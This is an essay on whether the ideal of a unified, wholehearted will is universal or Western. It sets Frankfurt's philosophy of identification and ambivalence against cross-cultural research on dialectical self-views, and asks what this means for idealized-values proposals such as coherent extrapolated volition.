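# Culture, contradictory self-views and the ideal of a unified self

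## Self-consistency, dialectical selves and wholeheartedness: the terms

People differ in how consistent their views of themselves are, and in how much inconsistency bothers them. Many cross-cultural psychologists report that East Asian samples describe themselves in more contradictory ways than Western samples do, and that the well-being of East Asians depends less on having one consistent identity. Philosophers have studied a related subject, the unity of the will, and some of them hold that being of one mind is good for any human being. Both bodies of work bear on theories of idealized values. On these theories, the wishes that count are those a person would have if, say, she knew more or were closer to the person she wants to be, and some versions favour wishes that cohere. One may suspect that this standard, though meant for everybody, reflects a single culture's picture of a healthy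 self.

Hana, an imaginary woman, describes herself as both generous and selfish. She is quiet and obedient with her parents but talks over her friends. At twenty she thought she was timid, but at thirty-five she no longer does. She has been offered a job in a distant city, and she wants both to take it and to stay near her family. Her name is familiar in both Japan and the Czech Republic, so it leaves open where she grew up, which should not matter yet.

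A friend might sum all this up by calling Hana inconsistent. The word runs together four different facts about her.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

When Hana calls herself both generous and selfish, she is describing her self-concept, the set of beliefs a person holds about what they are like. Psychologists call a general self-view internally consistent when it contains no opposed descriptions. Someone who gives themselves high ratings for both "outgoing" and "shy" has little internal consistency. The opposition is psychological rather than logical. Nobody can be generous and not generous in the same act, but many people are generous on some days and selfish on others, and Hana may be describing that mixture accurately. Of her four inconsistencies, contradictory self-description is the one that cross-cultural psychologists usually measure.

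Hana's two manners, one for her parents and one for her friends, are an example of variation across roles. Researchers study this by having people rate themselves on the same traits once for each role and then comparing the ratings. They call the similarity between the ratings cross-role consistency, or sometimes identity consistency. Hana could vary a great deal across roles without holding a contradictory view of herself, provided she includes the role in the description, as in "quiet at home, loud with friends". But a questionnaire that lists only the words "quiet" and "talkative" gives her no room to add when she is which, and she may well agree with both. Some of what psychologists count as contradictory self-description could therefore be variation across roles.

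Hana's loss of timidity is a change over time. Psychologists call the opposite stability, meaning how little a person's self-description changes between two dates. Her view of herself may have been free of contradictions both at twenty and at thirty-five, even though it changed in between.

The offer of work concerns what Hana wants, whereas the rest of her case concerns what she is like. Philosophers of the will discuss this kind of conflict, and most of them start from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2005) is a pair of his lectures about the human ability to notice one's own desires and respond to them. On Frankfurt's account, a person who notices a desire may identify with it, accepting it as hers and giving it some place, perhaps a low one, in the order of her preferences. Or she may externalize it, treating it as an intruder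 and giving it no place in that order. His example is a father who adores his son and finds in himself, out of nowhere, a desire to kill him. The father recoils. Frankfurt says that the father has the desire but does not really want to kill his son.

Ambivalence, in the strict sense, is wanting or valuing incompatible things without having settled which side one is on. Hana is ambivalent because she regards the wish to stay and the wish to go as equally her own and has not settled which of them she is for. A contrary desire is not enough to divide a will. The father has one, and it is clear where he stands. Nor is it enough to accept two wishes that one cannot satisfy together, as anyone does who turns down one dinner invitation for another. Ambivalence also differs from changing one's mind. Someone who resolves on Monday to stay and on Friday to leave is fickle, but she was not ambivalent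 on either day.

Contradictory self-descriptions and a divided will can occur separately. A nun who calls herself both patient and hot-tempered may have no doubt about her vows. A man who describes himself consistently, and has behaved the same way with everybody for thirty years, may lie awake wondering whether to leave his wife. These examples don't show how often the two conditions occur together. They may well do so often, but researchers have to check by measuring each one separately.

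The point has some bite because of the questionnaire that dominates the cross-cultural work. The Dialectical Self Scale has 32 items, and *Dialectical Thinking and Attitudes toward Action Inaction Beyond East Asia* (2017) describes its use with 3,797 college students in 19 nations or parts of nations. The students rated each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The scale has three parts, and the same work gives a sample item for each:

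- Tolerance of contradiction: students say whether they sometimes hold two beliefs that conflict.
- Cognitive change: they say whether their beliefs and attitudes often shift from one context to another.
- Behavioural change: they say whether they are often different people in different company.

The item about company is plainly about roles. The item about beliefs is listed under change, but it mentions contexts and not dates, so a man whose opinions have differed in the same way between the office and the dinner table for twenty years should agree with it. None of the three items mentions desires, let alone incompatible ones. All three concern how people see themselves, which may not match how they behave. A researcher therefore cannot tell from a high total alone which of Hana's inconsistencies a respondent shares.

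### Naive dialecticism and the two self-construals

The scale grew out of research on naive dialecticism, a set of lay beliefs about how the world works. "Naive" is not an insult here and, as in "naive physics", describes ideas people pick up without formal study. The psychologists Kaiping Peng and Richard Nisbett, who introduced the notion along with a series of experiments on reasoning, described three beliefs. The belief in change holds that the world is always in flux, so a description that is true today may be false next year. The belief in contradiction holds that opposites can both be true. Holism is the belief that one understands a thing only through the whole to which it belongs. Someone who holds all three would find Hana's account of herself unremarkable. She is generous and selfish, she will be different later, and neither "generous" nor "selfish" means much apart from the people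 she is with.

Believing such things about the world does not make a person contradictory or undecided. Someone could hold all three beliefs and have a uniform, predictable character. *Culture plays key role in people comfortable with contradiction and change* (Hamm, 2026) quotes a typical dialectical remark from the psychologist Julie Spencer-Rodgers, the lead researcher on a recent review of studies with the scale: "I love my partner, and sometimes they drive me absolutely crazy." The speaker has mixed feelings and sees no need to resolve them, but she may never have considered leaving.

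A second idea from psychology is self-construal, the way a person sees herself in relation to others. Markus and Kitayama (1991), in *Culture and the Self*, distinguished two kinds. A person with an independent self-construal sees herself as a separate individual whose own thoughts, feelings and abilities explain her behaviour. She might typically describe herself by saying "I am creative". A person with an interdependent self-construal sees herself mainly through relationships and roles, and her self-descriptions include other people, as in "I am very polite in front of my professor". She has opinions and talents too, but she regards them as tied to situations, and they guide her behaviour less. Markus and Kitayama placed the independent view chiefly in the United States and Western Europe, and the interdependent view in Japan and other Asian cultures, as well as in African, Latin American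 and many southern European ones. They offered these as general tendencies and suspected that their description of Americans best fits White, middle-class men.

The evidence is against treating the interdependent self and the dialectical self as one idea, although both entered psychology partly as accounts of East Asia. In *The Dialectical Self Around the World* (2026), Spencer-Rodgers and colleagues pooled 139 studies that had used the Dialectical Self Scale, with 23,629 participants in 28 countries. They found no relation between a country's score and its collectivism, the tendency to put the group before the individual, as Setionago reports in *East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change* (2026). Collectivism is closely related to interdependent self-construal, but not quite the same. Still, the result is a reason not to infer that people are at ease with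 contradiction because family and group are important in their culture.

### Who the samples are

In this literature, "East Asian" and "Western" mostly refer to university students in a few countries. Spencer-Rodgers and colleagues had data from more countries than most researchers, but according to Setionago, the majority of their participants were still students in cities. Many countries contributed only one or a few studies, and coverage of Africa and South Asia was sparse. Students in Seoul and Toronto may differ for reasons that have little to do with how a Korean farmer or a Canadian nurse sees herself.

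The choice of countries has also shaped the theory. In *Beyond the 'East-West' Dichotomy*, Vivian Vignoles and colleagues objected that researchers had relied far too much on contrasts between North Americans and East Asians, and that the usual questionnaires often fail to show the differences the theory predicts. They ran two surveys, one of 2,924 students in 16 nations and one of 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations. Some of the patterns fitted what Markus and Kitayama had expected, but Vignoles and colleagues needed seven dimensions to describe how people are independent or interdependent, and concluded that a simple contrast between the two was inadequate.

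Spencer-Rodgers told Hamm that individuals differ widely within every culture, that not everyone in East Asia thinks dialectically and that many people in Western cultures do. Knowing that Hana comes from Osaka should change our guess about how she answers the questionnaire, but not by enough to tell us what is good for her.

### Wholeheartedness and extrapolated volition

Wholeheartedness, in Harry Frankfurt's sense, is the opposite of ambivalence. A wholehearted person is undivided in her support for what she wants. She may still have contrary desires, as long as she does not side with them. In Frankfurt's lecture, a father wholeheartedly rejects the impulse to kill his son even while the impulse persists.

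Extrapolated volition is what a person would want under improved conditions, such as knowing more or being closer to the person she wishes to be. The term comes from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a future AI should aim to act on the wishes that people's extrapolated selves turn out to share. The idea is familiar when applied to one person. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of someone who wants revenge on a rival family but would give up that wish after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations.

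Yudkowsky also used the word "muddle" for self-contradiction within an extrapolated volition. The forum post *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* gives the example of a person who would resent being given something tomorrow and would equally resent not being given it. Hana might be muddled in this way about her job offer. She could regret either moving to the distant city or staying in her home town, and more information might not help.

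### The question and three answers to it

If a procedure idealizes people by making them of one mind, does it serve them or remake them on one culture's model?

Suppose such a procedure produces a Hana who wants to stay with her family and feels no pull towards the other city. It may have found what she wanted underneath, or it may have put a more decided woman in her place. Yudkowsky's formula, which LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes, seems to offer a way to tell, because it says the idealized people are to be "more the people we wished we were". If Hana wishes she could make up her mind, a decided Hana is closer to her own ideal, and it is hard to call the change an imposition. If she sees nothing wrong with being torn between two things she loves, the procedure has supplied an ideal she did not have. The case is harder if she wishes she were decided only because everyone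 around her treats indecision as a weakness.

The "if" in the question matters because an idealizing procedure might leave conflicts as it finds them, and whether Yudkowsky's would do so is open to dispute. Where an ideal comes from also doesn't settle whether it is good. An ideal that arose in one culture can be good for everyone, and even one that every culture shares can be bad for some of the people who try to live by it. Survey results therefore bear on the question only if people who accept contradictory descriptions of themselves can also be shown to live well with divided wills, or at least not to mind having them.

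Philosophers and psychologists give three relevant answers. The first is that a divided will is bad for anyone. Frankfurt writes about human beings in general, and he counts inhibiting ambivalence among the disorders so widespread that they help to define the human condition, but he still considers it harmful. On his view, Hana loses something by staying torn, whether she lives in Osaka or Chicago.

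An opposing view is that the unified self is a Western ideal that scholars have mistaken for a human one. It starts from Markus and Kitayama's suggestion that a view of the self "often assumed to be universal" may belong to some segments of Western culture. If so, a procedure that makes Hana single-minded might suit her in Chicago but harm her in Osaka, where she may have learned to regard opposing pulls as a normal part of being a daughter and a friend.

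One could also deny that unity is the ideal even in Chicago. On this view ambivalence can belong to a good life anywhere, so one can argue with Frankfurt without a cultural survey. In *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously*, Golden objects that the ideal of wholeheartedness turns ambivalence and conflict into defects of character. Golden prefers an ideal of humility, on which the self is multiple and precarious and grows through loss and through unsettling encounters with people unlike oneself. If Golden is right, Hana could lose something in either city from a procedure that settled her conflict for her, even if she was grateful for it afterwards.

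## The case that a divided will is bad for anyone

Frankfurt built his case over more than thirty years, starting from the question of what makes a desire a person's own. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) he observed that human beings have desires about their desires. His best-known example is an addict who hates his addiction. The addict craves the drug and also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the wish to abstain. When he takes the drug anyway, he feels overpowered by the craving. Frankfurt used "wanton" for a creature that has desires but no preference about which of them it acts on. He counted animals and small children as wantons, along with any addict who acts on his strongest craving and doesn't care which one it is.

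### How taking sides comes to an end

The addict's wish about his craving is itself a desire, so why should it represent him any more than the craving does? His wishes about the craving might also conflict, if he hates the addiction on most days but on others rather likes the person it has made him. He would then need a further desire to settle which of these attitudes he sides with, and perhaps another to settle that. Peeters argues in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that someone with an unresolved conflict among his desires about desires seems to return to wantonness unless a still higher desire resolves it, and this series of higher desires has no end.

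Frankfurt replies in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987) with an example from arithmetic. A man who adds up a column of figures and checks the sum could go on checking for ever. At some point he stops, and stopping need not be arbitrary, since he may be sure of the answer or may think that another check isn't worth the trouble. He decides that no more checking is warranted, which doesn't require him to conclude that no discrepancy would ever turn up (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, 2009). A person can settle which desire he is for in the same way. Frankfurt says that such a commitment "resounds endlessly", meaning that it answers in advance any higher-level question someone might raise.

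But people can also be half-hearted about their decisions, such as a decision to stop smoking. In "The Faintest Passion" (1992) Frankfurt therefore relied on satisfaction. A person identifies with a desire when he endorses it and is satisfied with doing so, which means he has no active interest in changing anything. This satisfaction is the absence of a wish for change, not a further wish, so it needs no endorsement of its own and the regress ends. The satisfied person need not think his condition the best possible. A man can be satisfied with his marriage while knowing that there are happier ones. He must, however, have reflected on himself and understood his condition, which wantons never do. It is less clear that this requirement excludes someone too depressed to want anything changed, since he may understand his condition quite well. Peeters doubts how far Frankfurt's successive answers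 succeed.

Repression raises a similar worry. In his lectures Frankfurt compares rejecting an unacceptable desire to an immune response, which may repress the desire without the person noticing. Davenport (2015), in *The Virtues of Ambivalence*, finds the most compelling version of the ideal in Frankfurt's earlier work, but he agrees that Frankfurt leaves the line between repression and wholeheartedness unclear. Hana could think hard about the distant city and turn it down, or she could repress her wish for it. Either way she might say that she has no interest in changing. The case for wholeheartedness should not cover her if she has only hidden the wish from herself.

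### Contrary desires after a side is taken

A person can be wholehearted and still have contrary desires, as the case of the father and his murderous impulse showed. Frankfurt adds that a rejected desire can even be irresistible, and that its power over the person is then like a tyrant's, based on force without authority.

Frankfurt's "Identification and Wholeheartedness" illustrates two ways of taking a side when desires conflict. Someone who wants to go to a concert and to see a film on the same evening can rank the two. If the concert is sold out, he goes to the film and is content. Someone who wants to congratulate an acquaintance on a success, but out of jealousy also wants to hurt him, gives the jealous desire no place in his ranking. If he gets no chance to congratulate the man, he doesn't settle for hurting him as the next best thing, though he may still be jealous.

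This limits how far cultural findings can count against Frankfurt. His view allows a student in Osaka to feel drawn to both home and the distant city, as long as she knows which desire she sides with.

In *The Unity of Identity*, Zillmer (2008) defends an ideal that is stricter than Frankfurt's and more open to objection. He argues that a person's desires, projects, group memberships and self-conceptions should ideally not conflict at all, and that conflict among them undermines autonomy, integrity, and the commitment that romantic love needs. If Hana chooses her family wholeheartedly but still aches for the city, she falls short of Zillmer's ideal but not Frankfurt's.

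### Why ambivalence defeats itself

In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), Frankfurt compares a divided will to a self-contradictory belief. Just as someone who both accepts and denies the same judgement is bound to be wrong, whatever the facts are, someone who is both for and against the same action is bound to act against himself, whatever he does. The unwilling addict can avoid this by abstaining, which goes against nothing he stands for. Hana cannot avoid it, because she sides equally with the wish to go and the wish to stay, so either choice will go against something she is for.

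The lectures supply an argument that does not depend on a moment of choice. Frankfurt distinguishes caring about something from merely wanting it. A man with an idle inclination to flick away a crumb wouldn't mind if the inclination vanished, but a man who cares about his work wants to go on wanting to do it, and tries to revive his interest if it fades. Caring therefore includes sustaining the desire over time. Someone ambivalent about what she cares for both sustains the desire and wants it to fade, even on days when she has nothing to decide.

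Frankfurt also values wholeheartedness as a form of peace with oneself. He takes from Spinoza the idea that the highest good we can hope for is acquiescence to oneself, which he reads literally as willing acceptance of the motives that move one. People need this because they can step back and look at their own minds, which deprives them of the ease animals have. Wholeheartedness restores some of that ease. Frankfurt grants that a person can be contented with himself in this sense and still suffer terribly and fail at everything. Wholeheartedness also does not make anyone good. According to Metapsychology's review of *The Reasons of Love*, he thinks that even a dreadfully wicked person can love himself, and that wholehearted love gives people the best chance of flourishing mainly because it frees their caring from disturbance.

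These arguments are universal in form, since none of them refers to a culture. Frankfurt's other argument for universal ends does not support the ideal of a unified will. In the lectures he lists things human beings cannot help caring about, such as staying alive, remaining healthy, having some contact with others, and being free of chronic suffering and endless boredom. He denies that these concerns come from "cultural habit", since we could make no sense of a person who loved death or isolation for its own sake. Being of one mind is not on the list and would not pass the same test, because we can make sense of someone who is content to be torn. The universality of the ideal must therefore come from the structure of the will, since any creature that can take sides among its own desires can also fail to do so.

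Frankfurt went further in "The Faintest Passion" and called it "a necessary truth about us" that we wholeheartedly desire to be wholehearted. *A Note on Wholeheartedness* (2010) remarks that this makes it odd that so many writers, from Augustine to Nietzsche, urged people to be single-minded, since everyone already wanted to be. It is also odd that some of their readers seem to respond with ambivalence. If Frankfurt is right, though, a procedure that made Hana of one mind would give her what she wants, wherever she grew up.

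### The divided self in psychology

Psychologists came to a similar ideal by thinking about patients and pupils. Prescott Lecky, in *Self-Consistency* (1945), held that people struggle to keep their ideas of themselves free of contradiction. Lecky thought a boy who sees himself as a bad speller will resist learning to spell, because success would contradict that view. Erik Erikson, in *Childhood and Society* (1950), held that a healthy adolescence leads to a sense of inner sameness and continuity that other people recognize, and an unhealthy one to confusion about one's roles. Sidney Jourard, in *The Transparent Self* (1964), traced illness to the strain of hiding behind roles. But his complaint was about concealment, and someone may behave differently with everyone she knows without concealing anything.

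*The Divided Self* (Donahue, Robins and colleagues, 1993) measured how divided people's self-views were in college students and a group of middle-aged women. The students rated themselves on the same 60 adjectives five times, once each as student, employee, son or daughter, friend and romantic partner. Donahue and colleagues then calculated how much of each person's ratings could be explained by a single profile common to all the roles. They called the remainder self-concept differentiation, which is another name for low consistency across roles. In both groups, people with more of it were less well adjusted and tended to be more depressed and have lower self-esteem.

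In *Trait Self and True Self*, Sheldon, Ryan and colleagues (1997) objected to the conclusion that people should try to be the same everywhere, because a person who never varied might simply be rigid. They suspected that varying does harm when it takes people away from what they feel is genuinely theirs. So they also measured authenticity, by asking participants how freely they had chosen to be the way they were in each role, and whether they felt tense and pressured in it.

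In their first study, 193 undergraduates at the University of Rochester rated themselves on 40 adjectives in the same five roles and filled in questionnaires on their well-being two weeks later. They saw themselves as most outgoing with friends, most conscientious at work and most neurotic as students, but those who were more outgoing than others in one role tended to be so in the rest. To score differentiation, Sheldon and colleagues averaged the correlations between a student's ratings in every pair of roles and subtracted the average from one. Students with higher scores reported more anxiety (a correlation of .34), depression (.37), stress (.38) and physical symptoms (.34), and less self-esteem (−.42). Authenticity was about as strongly correlated with better well-being on these measures.

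Students who differed more from role to role tended to feel less authentic (r = −.61), so Sheldon and colleagues asked whether authenticity could explain the harm. It largely explained the harm within single roles. Students were more satisfied with roles in which they felt authentic, and once that was taken into account, resembling their general self in a role added nothing to their satisfaction with it. But authenticity did not fully explain the differences between people, since students who differed more from role to role were still somewhat worse off than others who felt equally authentic.

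A second study, with 116 other students, also measured conflict by having participants rate how far the demands of each role clashed with those of every other. Sheldon and colleagues concluded that people do best when they feel authentic, when their roles don't conflict, and when they see themselves as much the same in all of them. The evidence for the last point is weak. With all three measures in the analysis, differentiation had a statistically significant link to only one of the five outcomes, physical symptoms. Its links to the other four were in the same direction but weaker.

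Later research has qualified the idea. *The Divided Self Revisited* reports that self-concept clarity, which is how clearly, confidently and consistently people can say what they are like, predicted adjustment better than sameness across roles did. Among 133 students, adding clarity to the analysis raised the variance explained by 9% to 33%, and results from 31 psychiatric inpatients were similar. Consistency is still involved, though, because psychologists usually define clarity to include not contradicting oneself. *The divided self and psychological (mal) adjustment* (2013), a meta-analysis, supported Donahue and colleagues overall but found a stronger link between a divided self and poor adjustment in more individualistic samples, which is a difficulty for the view that the harm is universal.

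All this evidence is correlational, so the direction of influence is unclear. A student may describe himself as a different person at work because he is miserable there. More importantly for the present question, participants did not report whether they had taken a side in any conflict among their desires. The closest measure was their ratings of clashing roles, which correlated with worse well-being on all five measures, most strongly with physical symptoms (.42). But a nurse whose hospital and children both need her on Saturday has clashing roles even if she has no doubt about where she should be.

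Self-determination theory, a school of psychology that Ryan founded with Edward Deci, is closer to Frankfurt's view. Its central claim is that people naturally tend towards integration. They take in rules and values from the people around them and, if conditions allow, fit these together with their other values until they can act on them with a sense of choice. A boy may at first practise the piano to avoid a scolding, later because he would feel guilty if he didn't, and eventually because music fits with the other things he cares about. Deci and Ryan regard this tendency as universal, although a controlling teacher or parent can block it.

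Integration in this sense doesn't require uniformity. Hana can be quiet with her parents and talk over her friends, and each behavior is integrated if she endorses it. Deci and Ryan also don't equate autonomy with independence, so a daughter can obey her parents autonomously. This makes the claim much harder to dismiss as a Western preference for self-reliance. Psychologists have since tested a related claim, about goals that people endorse as their own, in four cultures. One can accept that people tend to make their values their own without accepting that they are worse off whenever two of those values conflict.

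### Whether ambivalence is bad in itself

A woman loves her dead father but cannot forgive his drinking, and she regards both attitudes as her own. Because he is dead, she has no decisions left to make about how to treat him. Frankfurt's comparison with contradictory belief does little to show what is wrong with her condition. A person with contradictory beliefs is mistaken about something even if she never acts on them. The daughter's attitudes are opposed, but both may fit her father, who was a loving man and a drunk.

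Hana has to act before the offer lapses, but ambivalence need not stop her. She can accept the job, rent a flat and turn up on Monday morning while siding as much as ever with her wish to have stayed. People marry, emigrate and change careers in this state. Failing to decide blocks action, but one can decide without becoming wholehearted. The argument from self-defeat shows that Hana will lose something she stood for, which is bad for her, but it doesn't show that she would have been better off not standing for it.

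Frankfurt's texts suggest he would answer that blocked action is not the only problem with a divided will. Caring also involves looking after one's desires over time, and the daughter is both keeping up her love for her father and resisting it. Nor could she be satisfied in his sense, because as long as both attitudes are active, each gives her an interest in changing the other, even if she says she is content. If she really is at ease, he could say that she has taken a side after all, by wholeheartedly accepting a complicated attitude to her father because he is a complicated man.

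I find this a good answer to the daughter's case, but it has a price.

If everyone who is content counts as having taken a side, the claim that a divided will is bad for anyone is hard to test, because no contented person, in Japan or anywhere else, can be a counterexample. Frankfurt's defenders need a way to tell that a person is divided without relying on her being unhappy about it.

Frankfurt also concedes more than his language about disorders of the will suggests. In a footnote to the lectures, he allows that conflicts within one person may be irreducible, so that she must either cut off a part of herself or endure "tumultuous inner conflict". Wholeheartedness isn't under her direct control, but she can learn more about the things she loves, which will often show her that one of them matters to her more. In a passage quoted in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, he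 says that the chance of being wrong makes a wholehearted commitment risky, but neither impossible nor unjustified. He calls people "endlessly ambivalent" and, to keep the discussion simple, stipulates that the lovers in his account are not.

People who are changing their values present a different difficulty. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls the long process of growing from one set of values into another "aspiration", as when someone who finds opera dull sets out to love it. Payne (2026), in *Can Aspirants Love Themselves?*, argues that aspirants have to work through conflicts between their old and new values, and so are not wholehearted. For Frankfurt, loving oneself involves loving wholeheartedly whatever one loves. On this view, aspirants would not love themselves, although trying to become better looks like a form of self-love.

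Frankfurt could reply that the aspirant puts up with her conflict for the sake of where it leads, as a patient puts up with an operation. On this view, ambivalence is still bad for her but sometimes worth enduring. Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, reject even this view and argue that being ambivalent sometimes contributes to a person's well-being. But Frankfurt's reply is enough to limit what anyone may do on Hana's behalf. If she is halfway from one set of values to another, settling her conflict now could leave her wholeheartedly attached to the values she was growing out of.

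## The case that the unified self is a Western ideal

Lecky, Erikson, Jourard and Frankfurt all worked in the United States, and so did the psychologists who tested students for a divided self. Many cultural psychologists argue that people in much of the world admire someone who adapts to the people she is with and see little merit in behaving the same way with everyone.

Markus and Kitayama took their picture of the Western ideal from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who described the person as "a bounded, unique, more or less integrated motivational and cognitive universe". They summarized the independent self as "unitary" and "stable" and the interdependent self as "flexible" and "variable". They allowed that some sense of oneself is probably universal. People everywhere are likely to know that their bodies are separate from other bodies and that they are the same person from one day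 to the next. But it doesn't follow that people everywhere want to be the same with everyone they meet.

### Maturity as adjustment

For someone with an independent self, the main task is to find out what she is like inside and express it, so she may seem weak or false if she changes her manner with every listener. For someone with an interdependent self, the main task is to fit in with particular people, and she does this badly if she states her opinions regardless of who is listening. Markus and Kitayama cite the Japanese scholar Hamaguchi, who reported that people in Japan find blunt self-assertion childish. In 1994 Markus and Kitayama concluded that people with interdependent selves may see consistency as a sign of rigidity or immaturity rather than authenticity.

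The Japanese word *sunao* names a quality that such people may admire instead. Parents use it to praise a child who cooperates readily and with an open heart. According to the studies that Markus and Kitayama cite, Japanese parents think that the child expresses herself by working with others, and that giving way can show tolerance and self-control. An American might suppose that she has given up something of her own.

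Markus and Kitayama stress that an interdependent person needs a good deal of will to adjust well to others, because she has to control her own desires, private goals and emotions when they might disturb a relationship. Hana could be exercising this kind of self-control when she is quiet with her parents, rather than simply going along with them.

Markus and Kitayama also questioned whether the wish to avoid cognitive dissonance is universal, as psychologists had assumed. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when, for instance, they say one thing in public and believe the opposite in private. Someone who sees her roles as central to herself, and her private opinions as less important, should feel less of it. As evidence, they cite a study in which Iwao asked Japanese and American respondents to judge possible reactions to several situations. In one, a daughter brings home a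 man of another race whom she wants to marry. One possible reaction was to tell the couple that one favoured the marriage while privately thinking that one would never allow it. Among the Japanese, 44% rated this reaction best and 7% rated it worst, compared with 2% and 48% of the Americans.

Markus and Kitayama had these figures second-hand and give no sample sizes, but the gap is very wide. The study concerns sincerity, though, rather than the unity of the will. A father who gives this answer may be certain that he opposes the marriage and merely be hiding it, in which case Frankfurt could call him wholehearted. The study therefore counts far more against Jourard, who thought that hiding behind a role makes people ill, than against Frankfurt.

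### Opposites in balance

"Yin and Yang of the Japanese Self" (Kitayama and Markus, 1999) examined personality coherence, the sense that one's opposite tendencies fit together into a sensible whole. For Lecky, a person achieves this by removing contradictions from her idea of herself. Kitayama and Markus argued that she can also achieve it by balancing them, as yin and yang in Chinese thought are opposites that limit and complete each other. Hana might say that her selfishness keeps her generosity from ruining her, and that her generosity keeps her selfishness from driving away all her friends. Her view of herself would then be coherent even though it is inconsistent.

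Erikson's contrast between inner sameness and confusion leaves out this possibility. If Kitayama and Markus are right, a psychologist who finds opposite traits in someone's self-description can't tell from that alone whether the person feels scattered or whole.

People may not even agree on what counts as an opposite. Markus and Kitayama cite a study in which Schwartz and Bilsky compared the values of people in Australia, the United States, Spain, Finland, Germany, Israel and Hong Kong. In six of the seven samples, valuing independent thought and action conflicted with valuing restraint of one's impulses. In Hong Kong the two values seemed quite compatible. A Finnish researcher might therefore record a contradiction in someone from Hong Kong who held both values, even though that person would see none.

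Heine (2001) discussed consistency and flexibility among the main contrasts between North American and East Asian selves, and doubted that consistency serves the same purpose for both groups. This doubt fits Markus and Kitayama's theory. A woman guided by her inner traits needs to know which of two opposite traits is really hers, but if she is guided by her relationships, she needs to know what a daughter or a colleague should do, which she can know even if her traits remain unsettled.

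### Five studies of contradiction

The psychologists Peng and Nisbett, who introduced naive dialecticism, also tried to show that it influences reasoning. *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction* (1999) reports their five studies.

Peng and Nisbett began with proverbs, since these hold a culture's everyday wisdom. Some proverbs contain a contradiction, such as "Too humble is half proud", and others do not, such as "One against all is certain to fall". About 12% of the proverbs in a Chinese collection were contradictory, against fewer than 3% in an American one. Peng and Nisbett had 70 white American students and 41 students from Taiwan, all at the University of Michigan, rate how familiar, understandable and likable a selection of proverbs were and how often they used each one. The Americans greatly preferred American proverbs without contradictions to those with them, whereas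 the Taiwanese preferred Chinese proverbs with contradictions to those without.

The students might have preferred proverbs they grew up with, so Peng and Nisbett repeated the test with Yiddish proverbs in English translation, which should have been equally unfamiliar to everyone. The participants were 32 Chinese and 34 white, non-Jewish American graduate students in the natural sciences. The Chinese students liked the contradictory proverbs more than the Americans did, and the two groups did not differ in how much they liked the others.

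The same 66 people read about two everyday conflicts. In one, three mothers have grown-up daughters who reject many of their values. In the other, three college students complain that years of tests and grades have spoiled the fun of learning. Participants wrote about how each conflict arose and what the people in it should do. Peng and Nisbett classed an answer as dialectical if it found causes on both sides and tried to reconcile them. For the conflict between mothers and daughters, 72% of the Chinese participants gave a dialectical answer, compared with 26% of the Americans. For the students' conflict, about half of the Chinese participants did, compared with 12% of the Americans.

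Next, the participants chose between pairs of arguments for the same conclusion. One pair was about Aristotle's claim that heavier bodies fall faster. In Galileo's argument against it, a heavy body sits on top of a light one. The two together weigh more than the heavy body alone, so by Aristotle's rule they should fall faster. But the light body should also hold the heavy one back, so they should fall more slowly. Since both cannot happen, the rule is false. The rival, dialectical argument was only that Aristotle had ignored surrounding conditions such as wind. Another pair concerned the existence of God. Participants chose the argument in each pair that they found more convincing and the one they liked better, so each could choose the dialectical argument up to four times. The Chinese did so 2.22 times on average and the Americans 1.56 times. The difference was real but modest, and the Chinese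 average was close to an even split of two.

The last study had new participants, 102 students at Michigan and 136 at Beijing University. They rated how much they believed summaries of research findings on five subjects, from smoking to global warming. Some read only one finding on each subject, and others read two that seemed to conflict. American and Chinese students agreed on which finding in each pair was more plausible. Americans who read both findings believed the more plausible one more strongly than Americans who read it alone. Chinese students who read both believed the more plausible finding less, and the less plausible one more, than those who read only one.

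Peng and Nisbett explained these patterns with two rules of thumb. Americans assume that if two claims seem to conflict, one must be right and the other wrong, so they pick a side and defend it. Chinese people assume that each claim probably holds some truth, so they look for a middle way. The first rule can wrongly make people surer of a claim after they read evidence against it, and the second can wrongly make them find an implausible claim more credible after they read a more plausible one.

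These results support a divided self less than they seem to. In the study of conflicts, an answer counted as dialectical only if it tried to reconcile the two sides, so the Chinese students wanted to settle the quarrel between mothers and daughters without taking either side. If Hana approached her job offer this way, she might take the job for two years, or ask to work from home one week in four, and she could then be entirely of one mind about the compromise.

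### Aristotle and the middle way

Peng and Nisbett traced the American pattern to Aristotle's logic, especially the laws that no statement is both true and false and that every statement is one or the other. They traced the Chinese pattern to the *Yi Jing* (the Book of Changes), Daoism, and the Doctrine of the Mean, a Confucian teaching that favours a reasonable middle course. They saw the same preference in Chinese legal practice, where mediators who help the parties reach agreement have often mattered more than judges who decide for one side. In *Culture and Systems of Thought*, Nisbett, Peng and colleagues (2001) proposed the broader theory that different cultural practices give rise to different ways of thinking.

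The West also has dialectical thinkers, most famously Marx, but Peng and Nisbett argue that these thinkers treat contradiction as a stage on the way to something better, where a synthesis resolves a thesis and its opposite, at least for a time. In the Chinese tradition, as Peng and Nisbett describe it, the opposites remain unresolved.

If that is right, it could trouble Frankfurt, who modelled the harm of a divided will on the harm of contradictory belief. A reader who thought opposites could both be true might see no harm in contradictory belief. But the findings that Peng and Nisbett's participants read only appeared to conflict. Peng and Nisbett chose them that way to leave room for some truth in both. For example, one finding linked smoking with thinness in female students, and the other said that heavy doses of nicotine often lead to overweight, and both can be true. Frankfurt's argument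 concerns someone who is for and against the same action, and none of the five studies includes such a case.

### Attempts to repeat the findings

Two of Peng and Nisbett's five studies rest on proverbs, and a proverb that contradicts itself is often better written. "Too humble is half proud," for example, has a twist that "One against all is certain to fall" lacks. In *Proverb preferences across cultures*, Friedman, Chen and Vaid (2006) therefore asked whether people were responding to the contradiction or to the style. Chinese and American participants both rated Peng and Nisbett's contradictory proverbs as more likable, wiser and more poetic than the others. In a second set of proverbs, both groups rated the contradictory and noncontradictory ones alike.

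When Friedman and colleagues adjusted statistically for how poetic the proverbs were, both groups preferred the contradictory ones in both sets. Poetic style therefore does not fully account for the preference for contradiction. But Americans shared that preference, which is a problem for Peng and Nisbett.

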